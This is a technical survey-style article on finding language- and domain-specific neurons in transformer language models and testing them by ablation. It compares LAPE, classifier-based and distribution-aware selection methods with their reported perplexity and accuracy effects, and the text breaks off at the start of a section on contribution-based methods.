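# Finding and Testing Language-Specific and Domain-Specific Neurons in Language Models by Ablation

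## Neurons, ablation and the claim of specificity

Language-specific neurons are units in a language model whose activity is more strongly associated with one natural language, such as Chinese or French, than with others. Domain-specific neurons are associated in the same way with a subject, such as program code or medicine. Researchers look for both by recording the model's activity on different kinds of text. They test them by ablation, which means overriding the neurons' activity while the model runs and measuring what gets worse. Ablating under 1% of a model's neurons often badly damages its performance in one language.

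In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA-2-70B, a model that Meta trained mostly on English, to describe the feelings and the view of a climber on the summit of Everest. The prompt was in Simplified Chinese, and the intact model answered in the same script with a fluent passage about excitement and pride. The researchers then set to zero the 5,153 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, that they had tied to Simplified Chinese. They had picked these neurons with LAPE, a score that is low when a neuron fires for one or two languages and seldom for others. After this ablation, the model's answer opened with a sentence in Traditional Chinese, repeated it in English, and continued in Traditional Chinese with Latin letters inserted into the mountain's name.

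After the ablation, the model's answer stayed on topic and kept much of its Chinese grammar, but it no longer kept to one script and one language. GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10, and ablating the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing randomly chosen neurons left it at 4.18. The damage was greatest in Chinese but not confined to it. Japanese fell by 0.55 points and French by 0.63, while Vietnamese barely changed.

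### What a feed-forward block computes

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position alone. Both read from a running vector called the residual stream and add their output to it. The feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023).

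In its plain form, leaving out constant terms, the block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xW_1)\,W_2 = \sum_j f(x \cdot w_j)\,u_j .$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position. The matrix $W_1$ expands it into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide, $f$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and $W_2$ projects the result back. The sum on the right, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also writes out, has one term per hidden unit, and this is why it makes sense to talk about single neurons at all. A neuron is one such unit: its input weights $w_j$, its activation $f(x \cdot w_j)$ and its output weights $u_j$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) offers an intuitive picture, in which the input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text and the output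 weights are a value that favours the tokens likely to follow. (Tokens are the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes.)

Most recent models use a gated form instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, all with a third matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(f(xW_1) \otimes xW_3\big)\,W_2 = \sum_j f(x \cdot w_j)\,(x \cdot v_j)\,u_j .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $v_j$ is the column of $W_3$ for neuron $j$. Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 units to 2,048 to offset the parameters added by the extra matrix. The gated versions still predicted missing text slightly better, though Shazeer offers no explanation for the improvement. SwiGLU, the variant in which $f(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, was later used in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

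Gating makes a neuron's activity the product of two factors. Researchers mostly measure the gate activation, which is the output of $f$ before the multiplication. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever its gate activation exceeds zero. This ignores the other factor, $x \cdot v_j$, which can take either sign and any size, so a neuron with a large gate activation may contribute very little. Zeroing the gate activation, however, removes the neuron's whole term regardless of the other factor.

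By this definition LLaMA-2-7B has about 352,000 neurons and LLaMA-2-70B about 2.29 million, so "1% of the neurons" means some 3,500 units in the small model and 23,000 in the large one. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, list 1,359,872 neurons for the same 7B model. That is 42,496 per layer, the total you get by counting every output of every matrix in the layer, including those in the attention block. Percentages in their paper and in Tang and colleagues therefore refer to different sets of units.

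### Ablation, loss and perplexity

Zero ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's average over other inputs. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, fixed German neurons at their average on English text. This removes the information that the text is German but keeps any constant part of the activation that later parts of the model rely on. In a gated block, if the researcher fixes only the gate activation at its average, the factor $x \cdot v_j$ still varies with the input, and so does the neuron's output. Setting the gate activation to zero avoids this because the product is then zero, but zero may be a value that the neuron rarely takes.

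The usual yardstick for the damage is how well the model predicts real text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next, averaged over the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

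A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so adding a fixed amount to the loss multiplies the perplexity. An extra 0.7 roughly doubles it, from 5 to 10 in a language the model predicts well and from 40 to 80 in one it predicts badly. Raw differences in perplexity therefore exaggerate the effect of ablation on languages the model predicts badly. Ratios of perplexity or differences in loss give a fairer comparison.

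Recordings show which neurons fire on German, but they establish only a correlation between neuron and language. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, an activation may carry information about a feature without influencing what the model does. Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary, that is, whether the model's predictions get worse without it.

Quirke and colleagues show that a neuron can detect a language accurately yet have little effect on the model's loss when ablated. In Pythia 70M, a small research model with checkpoints saved throughout training, they found 229 neurons that at some point distinguished German from English with high accuracy, many of them only briefly and early in training. Ablating these neurons one at a time usually had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. But ablating one neuron in layer 3 of the fully trained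 model raised the loss on German by more than 10%. This neuron already separated the two languages well by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss by only 0.4%. The rest of the model came to depend on it gradually, as later neurons that complete common German phrases began to rely on its signal.

A null result from ablation is weaker evidence than a positive one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate one attention layer, a later layer appears to take over its function, so a component can contribute to the intact model's output and still seem dispensable. A neuron can also be necessary without being sufficient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that corrupting activations in a clean run tests whether they are necessary, while restoring them in a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient. *Large-scale Neuron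 Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests both for the agreement of "an" with a following vowel, which is a much narrower target than a whole language. Its experiments first zero six neurons spread over six layers, with six random neurons as a baseline. They then keep the original six and a few neurons that are always on, and zero the rest of the feed-forward blocks in the tested layers. The six neurons pass both tests.

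A neuron may also serve several purposes, a property called polysemanticity, which complicates ablation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Ablating it as a "Korean neuron" also interferes with the other three. The best-known explanation, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) develops, is that a model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that polysemanticity can arise without this shortage of neurons, because features that do not overlap at all still produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

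### Three claims that often pass for one

The phrase "language-specific neuron" can mean three things, and papers shift between them. It can mean that a neuron responds to French, for example, which is tested by recording its activations. It can mean that the model needs the neuron to process French, which is tested by ablating the neuron and measuring the effect on French text. Or it can mean that the model needs the neuron only for French, which also requires measuring the effect on everything else. This last claim is the hardest to support because the list of other things to test has no natural end.

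Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested how much the slide matters. On LLaMA-2-7B they zeroed neurons that LAPE had tied to a language, the same number of random neurons, and neurons that they had chosen by estimating each one's contribution to the model's output. Then they ran multiple-choice exams in three languages. These are the results, in per cent correct, for the neurons meant to be Vietnamese:

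| Neurons zeroed | English exam | Chinese exam | Vietnamese exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Chosen by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Chosen by contribution | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

The LAPE neurons respond to Vietnamese, but they were not necessary for it on this test. Ablating them raised the Vietnamese score by a point, and ablating random neurons did more harm. The neurons chosen by contribution were necessary for Vietnamese but not exclusive to it, because ablating them also lowered the English score by more than ten points. Le and Li call such neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive", which seems right.

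The exams are an insensitive measure, though. All three offer four options, so guessing earns 25%, and the intact model scored only about ten points above that in Chinese and twelve in Vietnamese. The results also don't overturn those of Tang and colleagues, who measured perplexity and written answers, because a model could plausibly lose its ability to write Vietnamese well and still choose the right option.

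A language can also depend heavily on neurons that it shares with a related language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the neurons its method assigns to Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01. Ablating 232 neurons assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised it by 1.24, which multiplied the perplexity by about 3.5. Japanese perplexity rose about 2.5-fold in the same run.

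A comparison with random neurons does not establish specificity either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models. For most tasks, it found a set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks whose ablation hurt the task more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. By the usual standard, these sets were necessary. Yet ablating the set for a different task did nearly as much harm, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points under one selection method and 5.4 under the other, so the components were important across tasks. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific, and ablating each one damaged its own task far more than the others. That is encouraging for work on language neurons, although the tasks here were not languages. To support a claim of specificity, researchers need to test every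 set of neurons against every language.

Gurnee and colleagues measured something like this grid for single neurons. Zeroing one French neuron in a 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French by 8% and left other contexts nearly unchanged. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by 0.2%. They still declined to call the French neuron purely French, because it also fires on French names within other text and nobody can rule out that it responds to some other rare input.

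### From shared neurons to language neurons

Early work on multilingual models looked for neurons shared across languages. It studied encoders such as multilingual BERT, which turn text into vectors for other programs to use and do not generate text. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) asked whether such models keep grammatical information in the same place across 43 languages. A "neuron" here is one coordinate of a word's vector, which has 768 coordinates in multilingual BERT. For each language and grammatical category, they picked the 50 most informative coordinates and found that two languages shared about 20% of them on average, compared with roughly 6.5% expected by chance. The overlap was wide for grammatical number but minimal for mood. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that the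 neurons with the largest effect on grammatical agreement in multilingual BERT recur across different sentence structures.

Decoders, the models that generate text, pose a different problem because they have to produce words in a particular language, however much their internal processing is shared across languages. Kojima and colleagues give this as their reason for expecting language-specific processing in decoders. In 2024, they and Tang and colleagues, in separate studies, moved the search from single neurons in small models to sets of thousands of neurons in models with billions of parameters.

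The two studies disagree about how much language neurons overlap. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, while Kojima and colleagues found under 5% overlap for every pair of languages. In one small model that only Kojima and colleagues tested, Chinese and Japanese shared just 27 neurons out of 2,000, but both studies included LLaMA-2 models. The selection rules probably explain much of the gap, because they affect how exclusive language neurons appear. Kojima and colleagues score a neuron for Chinese by how well its activity separates Chinese from all other languages, including Japanese, so a neuron that fires for both gets a poor score for either. LAPE, the method Tang and colleagues used, can assign a neuron to two languages.

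Anyone who wants to use such neurons therefore has to answer four questions. Which neurons are the candidates, given that different selection rules return different sets? What should replace their activations during ablation? How much more does ablation damage the target language or domain than all the others? If the difference is large, can the neurons be used to switch the output language, strengthen a weak language, or permanently remove an ability from the model?

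## Choosing neurons by when they fire

The most direct way to find candidates is to run text in several languages through a model, record each neuron's activity, and keep the neurons that behave differently for one language. This takes little compute, because one pass over the text covers every neuron and the model needs no further training. The methods differ in what they record. LAPE uses only how often a neuron fires, Kojima and colleagues use its average output, and a method from 2026 uses the full distribution of its activations. On the same model, they can select mostly different neurons.

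### LAPE step by step

Tang and colleagues started with about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages: English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They worked mainly with base models, which have had no training in following instructions, to limit other influences on the neurons. For every neuron $j$ and language $k$ they measured the firing probability, which is the share of tokens on which the gate activation $a_j$ exceeds zero:

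$$p_j^k = P(a_j > 0 \mid \text{language } k).$$

A neuron's seven firing probabilities need not add up to one, since it may fire on most tokens in every language. Dividing each by their sum turns them into shares, and LAPE is the entropy of those shares:

$$q_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \log q_j^k .$$

The entropy is zero if the neuron fires for one language only. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron fires equally often for all of them. With seven languages the maximum is 1.95. With three it is 1.10, as for these invented neurons:

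| Neuron | Firing rate, French | Firing rate, Chinese | Firing rate, Japanese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Neuron A has shares of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, which contribute 0.09, 0.14 and 0.14 to its entropy. It looks like a French neuron. Neuron B has no preference. Neuron C is positive on every token, so it gets the same score as neuron B. But if its average activation were 3.0 on Japanese text and 0.5 on the other two languages, you could recognise Japanese text from this neuron alone, and LAPE would still not select it.

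Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. However, a neuron that rarely fires can also have a low score. One that fires on 2% of French tokens and 0.1% of the rest has the same proportions as neuron A, and therefore the same entropy. To exclude such neurons, they pool the firing probabilities of all neurons in all languages and use the 95th percentile as a minimum. In LLaMA-2-70B the minimum is 0.515, so a neuron must fire on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language.

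The same minimum firing rate also determines which languages a neuron belongs to, as *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. A neuron belongs to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the minimum. A neuron with a rate of 0.60 for French and 0.55 for Spanish belongs to both, but if its Spanish rate were 0.50, it would belong only to French. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as language-specific if its entropy is low. With seven languages, a neuron that fires equally for two of them and never for the others has an entropy of 0.69, well below the maximum of 1.95.

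To separate these cases, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest firing probability from the entropy, which favours neurons that fire often for at least one language. With a multiplier of 0.34, the value their procedure gives for Llama-3.1-8B, neuron A's score drops from 0.37 to 0.16, while the score of the nearly silent neuron with the same proportions drops only to 0.36. They then count the languages in which a neuron exceeds the minimum. They call the neuron "language-specific" if it does so in one language, "language-related" if in several but not all, and "general" if in all of them.

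Zhang and colleagues also selected neurons using answers to mathematics problems in ten languages, whereas Tang and colleagues used encyclopedia text. In a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for such problems, zeroing a language's specific and related neurons together lowered accuracy in that language more than zeroing the specific ones alone. A method that keeps only the specific neurons would therefore miss some that affect accuracy in that language.

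### What the LAPE neurons do to perplexity

To test their selection, Tang and colleagues used a million tokens per language of Wikipedia text from after September 2022, which neither LLaMA-2 nor BLOOM could have seen in training. BLOOM is a multilingual model whose training text was much more balanced across languages than LLaMA-2's. They set each language's neurons to zero in turn and measured the change in perplexity on every language. This gives a grid, with the ablated language down the side and the tested language across the top. If the neurons are specific, the large changes lie on the diagonal.

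They compared LAPE with four other ways of choosing 1% of the neurons or parameters in LLaMA-2-7B:

- A simple frequency rule calls a neuron French if it fires on more than 95% of French tokens.
- An entropy rule works like LAPE but uses the neuron's average activation in place of its firing probability.
- A training-based rule fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on 52,000 instructions in each language, then looks for weights that changed little for one or two languages and a lot for the others.
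- A random choice serves as the baseline.

Only LAPE gave a clear diagonal. The frequency rule probably fails because it never compares languages, and a neuron that fires on nearly every French token may well fire on nearly every token in other languages too. It is more surprising that the average-activation rule fails, since it accounts for how strongly a neuron fires and would cut neuron C's score from 1.10 to 0.74. In the experiment it caused interference between languages, and ablating the Indonesian neurons also damaged Spanish. This may be because average activations can be negative or close to zero, and dividing them by their total then no longer gives meaningful shares.

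The diagonal pattern also appeared in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2, which come from different developers. This is good evidence that LAPE finds neurons that matter to the languages it assigns them to. But the grids show raw changes in perplexity, so it is safer to compare numbers within a column, where the tested language stays the same, than along a row.

Tang and colleagues also varied the share of neurons they selected in LLaMA-2-70B from 0 to 10%, ablating the French ones each time. French perplexity rose substantially. The effect on most other languages stayed fairly small, but Spanish perplexity also rose. Selecting 10% gives about 229,000 neurons across the seven languages, so the ranking evidently stays informative far beyond the usual 1%.

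At the 1% cut, LLaMA-2-70B has about 23,000 language neurons, distributed as follows:

| English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 836 | 5,153 | 6,082 | 6,154 | 4,980 | 6,106 | 5,216 |

These counts add up to about 34,500, so the average neuron on the list belongs to one and a half languages. English has about a sixth as many neurons as each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues suspect that English needs few neurons of its own because it makes up 89.7% of the training data.

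Their counts for BLOOM fit this explanation. English makes up only a third of BLOOM's training text and has about 450 neurons, not far below the 550 to 920 for Vietnamese, Chinese, French and Spanish. Indonesian, which has the least training text of the six languages tested, has about 2,800. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also finds the fewest neurons for English in every model it tests, and very high shares for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some of them.

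Another possible explanation is the way LAPE selects neurons. It counts only neurons that mark a language by firing. A neuron that fires equally for the six other languages and is silent for English distinguishes English perfectly, but its entropy is 1.79, close to the maximum, so LAPE will not select it. If a model mostly treats English as the default and uses its neurons to signal other languages, LAPE would find few English neurons, even if the model relied heavily on neurons that are silent for English.

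### Each neuron as a classifier

Kojima and colleagues treated every neuron as a language detector and measured its accuracy. They took 500 texts in each of six languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For each text, they averaged the neuron's output over all the tokens. The method comes from earlier work on neurons for particular words, which used the highest output in the text. An average suits languages better because a text's language is the same throughout.

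To score a neuron for German, they ranked all 3,000 texts by this number and used average precision to measure how close to the top the 500 German ones came. You go down the ranking, and at each German text you note what fraction of the texts so far are German. The score is the average of these fractions. If two of six texts are German, a neuron whose ranking puts them first and third scores the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. If its ranking puts them fifth and sixth, it scores the average of 1/5 and 2/6, or 0.27.

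With 500 German texts among 3,000, a perfect detector scores 1 and an uninformative neuron scores about 0.17. The lowest possible score is about 0.09, for a neuron that ranks every German text below every other text. Such a neuron is as informative as the perfect detector because its output is always lowest for German, so Kojima and colleagues kept both the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each language. In their plots, the top neurons had higher outputs on the target language than on the others, and the bottom neurons had lower outputs.

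Their best evidence for keeping both groups comes from holding the chosen neurons at values typical of one language while the model wrote from an empty prompt. In a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, the intended language appeared in 12% of the texts before the intervention. Averaged over the six languages, this rose to 55% with the top neurons, 60% with the bottom neurons and 93% with both. Some of the gain from combining them may come from changing twice as many neurons. But for Chinese, changing the top 1,000 produced the right language 1% of the time, while changing the bottom 1,000 produced it 89% of the time. Since the two groups are the same size, the neurons that go low clearly contribute something for Chinese that the top neurons don't.

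This method would catch neuron C, because every Japanese text would rank above every text in another language. Unlike LAPE, though, it has the drawback that each language gets exactly 2,000 neurons, whether the model has 500 good detectors for it or 20,000, so you can't tell from the counts that English has fewer than French. The number 1,000 is only a default. In a small XGLM model (a multilingual family from Meta), overriding more neurons generally gave better control of the output language up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. Beyond that, the text became incoherent.

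### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* keeps LAPE's seven languages and its focus on the gate activation, but does not reduce the activation to "positive" or "not positive". For each neuron and language, it builds a histogram of the activation over 100,000 tokens, a thousandth of the text that Tang and colleagues used. It then measures how much the histograms of each pair of languages overlap. If $d_j^k(v)$ is the density of neuron $j$'s activation values in language $k$, the overlap between languages $k$ and $m$ is

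$$S_j[k,m] = \int \min\big(d_j^k(v),\, d_j^m(v)\big)\,dv .$$

An overlap of 1 means that the two distributions are identical, and 0 means that they have no values in common.

The method then divides the seven languages into two groups, which can be done in 63 ways. It scores each division by the largest overlap between any two languages in different groups, and chooses the division with the lowest score. The smaller group becomes the neuron's label. The method keeps only the 1% of neurons whose chosen divisions have the lowest scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, the threshold is about 0.40.

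Suppose neuron C's French and Chinese distributions overlap by 0.90, while Japanese overlaps with French by 0.15 and with Chinese by 0.20. If Japanese is put in its own group, the worst pair overlaps by 0.20. Any other division separates French from Chinese, so its worst pair overlaps by 0.90. The neuron therefore gets the label Japanese, and its overlap of 0.20 easily passes the threshold. Neuron A is less certain. Its French distribution can share at most 0.03 with the others above zero and at most 0.40 below zero, so the overlap can't exceed 0.43, but it could fall on either side of the threshold.

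The selected neurons are almost the same with anywhere from 50 to 800 histogram bins, and with several other standard measures of how far two distributions differ in shape. Measures that also depend on the size of the activations select quite different neurons, because they favour neurons whose activation varies a lot.

#### How much damage the neurons do

The paper tests its neurons with mean ablation, replacing each neuron's activation with its average over the other six languages. An appendix repeats the test with zero ablation. The table shows how much ablation increases Llama-3.1-8B's loss on Wikipedia text in the target language. "DA" stands for the distribution-aware method, and only neurons that it assigns to a single language are included.

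| Language | Neurons, LAPE | Neurons, DA | Mean ablation, LAPE | Mean ablation, DA | Zero ablation, LAPE | Zero ablation, DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 0.00 | 1.47 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 0.92 | 1.66 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
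| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 2.17 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Average | 655 | 425 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Under mean ablation, the new method does about twice as much damage as LAPE with about two thirds as many neurons. Its damage per neuron, calculated for each language and then averaged, is 4.9 times LAPE's, and 5.4 times on FLORES, a set of professionally translated sentences. Chinese is the exception because the table leaves out the neurons it shares with Japanese.

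The contrast is clearest for English. Ablating the 61 neurons that LAPE finds has no measurable effect, while ablating the 188 that the new method finds raises the loss by 1.47, which more than quadruples the perplexity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses this result as its main evidence that activations below zero carry information. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons have a negative average activation on English text in the three models for which the paper reports this share, so counting positive activations is bound to miss these neurons.

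With zero ablation, however, the English damage falls from 1.47 to 0.01. In Llama-3.1-8B, these neurons average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on the other languages. Most of them respond to other languages and are labeled English only because English is the smaller group. Setting them to zero on English text therefore changes little, whereas setting them to 0.69 gives the rest of the model a false signal that the text is in another language.

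So the large number shows that the model's English depends on these neurons staying inactive, not that they hold something the model needs to write English. This also supports the second explanation for LAPE's low English counts, that much of what marks English in these models is the absence of a signal.

The paper treats the gap between the two kinds of ablation as peculiar to English, but its figures also show one for French, where the damage falls from 1.21 to 0.30, and for Spanish, where it falls from 1.84 to 0.17. This is odd, because the average replacement value for these neurons is practically zero (−0.03 for French and −0.01 for Spanish). My best reading is that a few neurons with unusual averages cause most of the damage.

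Much of the method's lead comes from the choice of ablation. Under zero ablation, its neurons do about 2.4 times as much damage each as LAPE's, instead of 4.9 times, and their average total damage is slightly lower than LAPE's. The lead also varies between models. Under mean ablation it is about 4.6 times in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, but only about 1.3 times in Qwen3-4B, where LAPE's neurons already do heavy damage in most languages. Dividing by the number of neurons also favours short lists if the first few neurons on a list matter most. Even so, the new method finds neurons that LAPE misses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two lists share only 989 neurons. Mean-ablating the 1,983 neurons that only the new method selects raises the target language's loss by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.10 for the 3,598 that only LAPE selects.

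#### Effects on reading and arithmetic

The same paper checked whether the damage extends to tasks. Belebele is a reading test with 900 four-option questions per language, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems per language, here in five of the seven languages. These are the average drops in accuracy in the target language under mean ablation, in percentage points:

| Model and test | LAPE | Distribution-aware |
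|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Belebele | 2.75 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MGSM | 6.96 | 9.44 |
| SmolLM3, Belebele | 2.46 | 5.56 |
| SmolLM3, MGSM | 3.60 | 7.76 |

Average accuracy in the other languages changed by less than one point in every case. The 4.94-point drop on Belebele is over a fifth of the intact Llama model's margin above chance, because the model scores only 47% and random guessing would score 25%.

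English again makes a large difference. On MGSM, ablating the new method's English neurons lowers Llama-3.1-8B's English score by 12 points, against 0.4 for LAPE's. Without English, the average drops on that test are nearly equal, at 8.8 and 8.6 points. For Japanese, ablating LAPE's larger set of neurons lowers the score more, by 23.6 points against 15.2. In SmolLM3, the new method still causes a clearly larger average drop without English, at 7.2 points against 3.6.

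### What each choice costs

All these methods define a language neuron by contrast with other languages, so the result depends on which other languages the researcher includes. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this for LAPE. Consider a neuron that fires on 60% of Danish and Swedish tokens and 3% of English and Chinese ones. If the set contains Danish, English and Chinese, the neuron's entropy is 0.37 and it looks specific to Danish. Adding Swedish raises the entropy to 0.88, and the neuron then looks specific to Scandinavian languages.

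Real models contain many such neurons. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, ran LAPE on Llama-3.1-8B with 21 languages and found that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. The problem is more serious when the set of languages leaves out the model's main one. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* computes LAPE over twelve languages, from Maltese to Nepali, none of them English. A neuron that fires for both Icelandic and English would be classified there as an Icelandic neuron.

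*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule that is applied to each language separately. It scores a neuron by how often its activation exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold and selects the highest-scoring neurons. The paper's formula computes that threshold from the neuron's own activations in the language, which would give every neuron a score of about 10%. The text also mentions the overall distribution of activations, which makes more sense as the basis for the threshold. With either threshold, the rule doesn't compare languages, so it can select neurons that are strongly active in all of them. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, the neurons it selects are largely different from those LAPE selects.

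The script of the corpus also affects which neurons LAPE selects. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, ran LAPE on the same sentences in their normal script and in Latin letters. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two runs mostly selected different neurons, though they should have agreed if LAPE found neurons for a language such as Hindi regardless of script. For languages with non-Latin scripts, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either was typically below 0.3. The neurons for romanised text also had almost no overlap with those for English. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set.

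An unstable method could produce the same result, but another of their experiments makes that explanation unlikely. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, LAPE selected many of the same neurons, with agreement often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The selection therefore seems to depend much more on spelling and vocabulary than on word order. The split between scripts also persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understand romanised text better. A "Hindi neuron" found with a Wikipedia corpus is more precisely a neuron for Hindi in Devanagari script, and ablating it may affect Hindi in Latin letters much less.

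Selecting the lowest 1% of neurons guarantees that 1% will qualify, whatever the model is like. The frequent statement that under 1% of a model's neurons are language-specific is therefore largely a consequence of the cut-off. The experiments do show, however, that ablating such a small set can do a lot of damage. A fixed share also means that the more neurons are selected for one language, the less room there is for others. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, Tibetan alone has 1,492 neurons, which is roughly a third of the list if it contains 1% of the model's neurons, or about 4,600.

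LAPE's minimum firing rate excludes a different group, neurons that are specific to one language but fire on too few of its tokens. In LLaMA-2-70B, where the minimum is 0.515, a neuron that fires on half of all Japanese tokens and never on anything else is excluded, even though its entropy is zero, the best possible score. A neuron that responds only to one French verb ending would be excluded too. LAPE is therefore biased towards neurons that fire on most of a language's tokens over those that handle particular words or constructions in it.

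The distribution-aware method is less sensitive to its cut-off. In SmolLM3, when the share rose from 1.5% to 5%, the average damage from ablating single-language neurons increased only from 1.47 to 1.64. Most of the effect comes from the neurons at the top of the ranking.

Counting only positive activations discards differences among negative values and differences in strength among positive ones. With SiLU, the activation function in the Llama models, negative values never go below about −0.28, so a neuron has little room to signal anything in that range. It may matter more that this count misses neurons that are strongly active for most languages and quiet for one.

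The sign is even less useful for the neuron's full activity, the product of the gate activation and the second factor. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* finds that this product is positive about half the time in every layer, whatever the language, so its firing rate gives almost no information about language. Selecting neurons by the product, while still ablating the gate activation, lowered the ratio of on-target to off-target damage in Llama-3.1-8B from 23 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 274 to 194 for the distribution-aware method.

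Even the product leaves out the output weights, so a neuron can fire for French alone and write almost nothing that later layers use.

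## Choosing neurons by what they contribute

A neuron adds $h_j u_j$ to the residual stream, where $h_j = f(x \cdot w_j)(x \cdot v_j)$ is its full activity and $u_j$ holds its output weights. This addition can be tiny even if the neuron fires often, and even a large addition has no effect on the model's output if later layers don't use that direction or another neuron cancels it.

Contribution-based methods estimate what would change if a neuron were missing. They differ mainly in whether they estimate the change in the output of the neuron's own layer or in the model's final prediction.

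### Removing each neuron from its layer

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, define the importance of a neuron $N$ for a document $c$ as the distance between the layer's output with the neuron and without it:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2 .$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, $T$ is the layer, and $T_{\setminus N}$ is the same layer with the neuron's weights set to zero. Computing this directly requires rerunning the layer once per neuron for each document, which is very slow.

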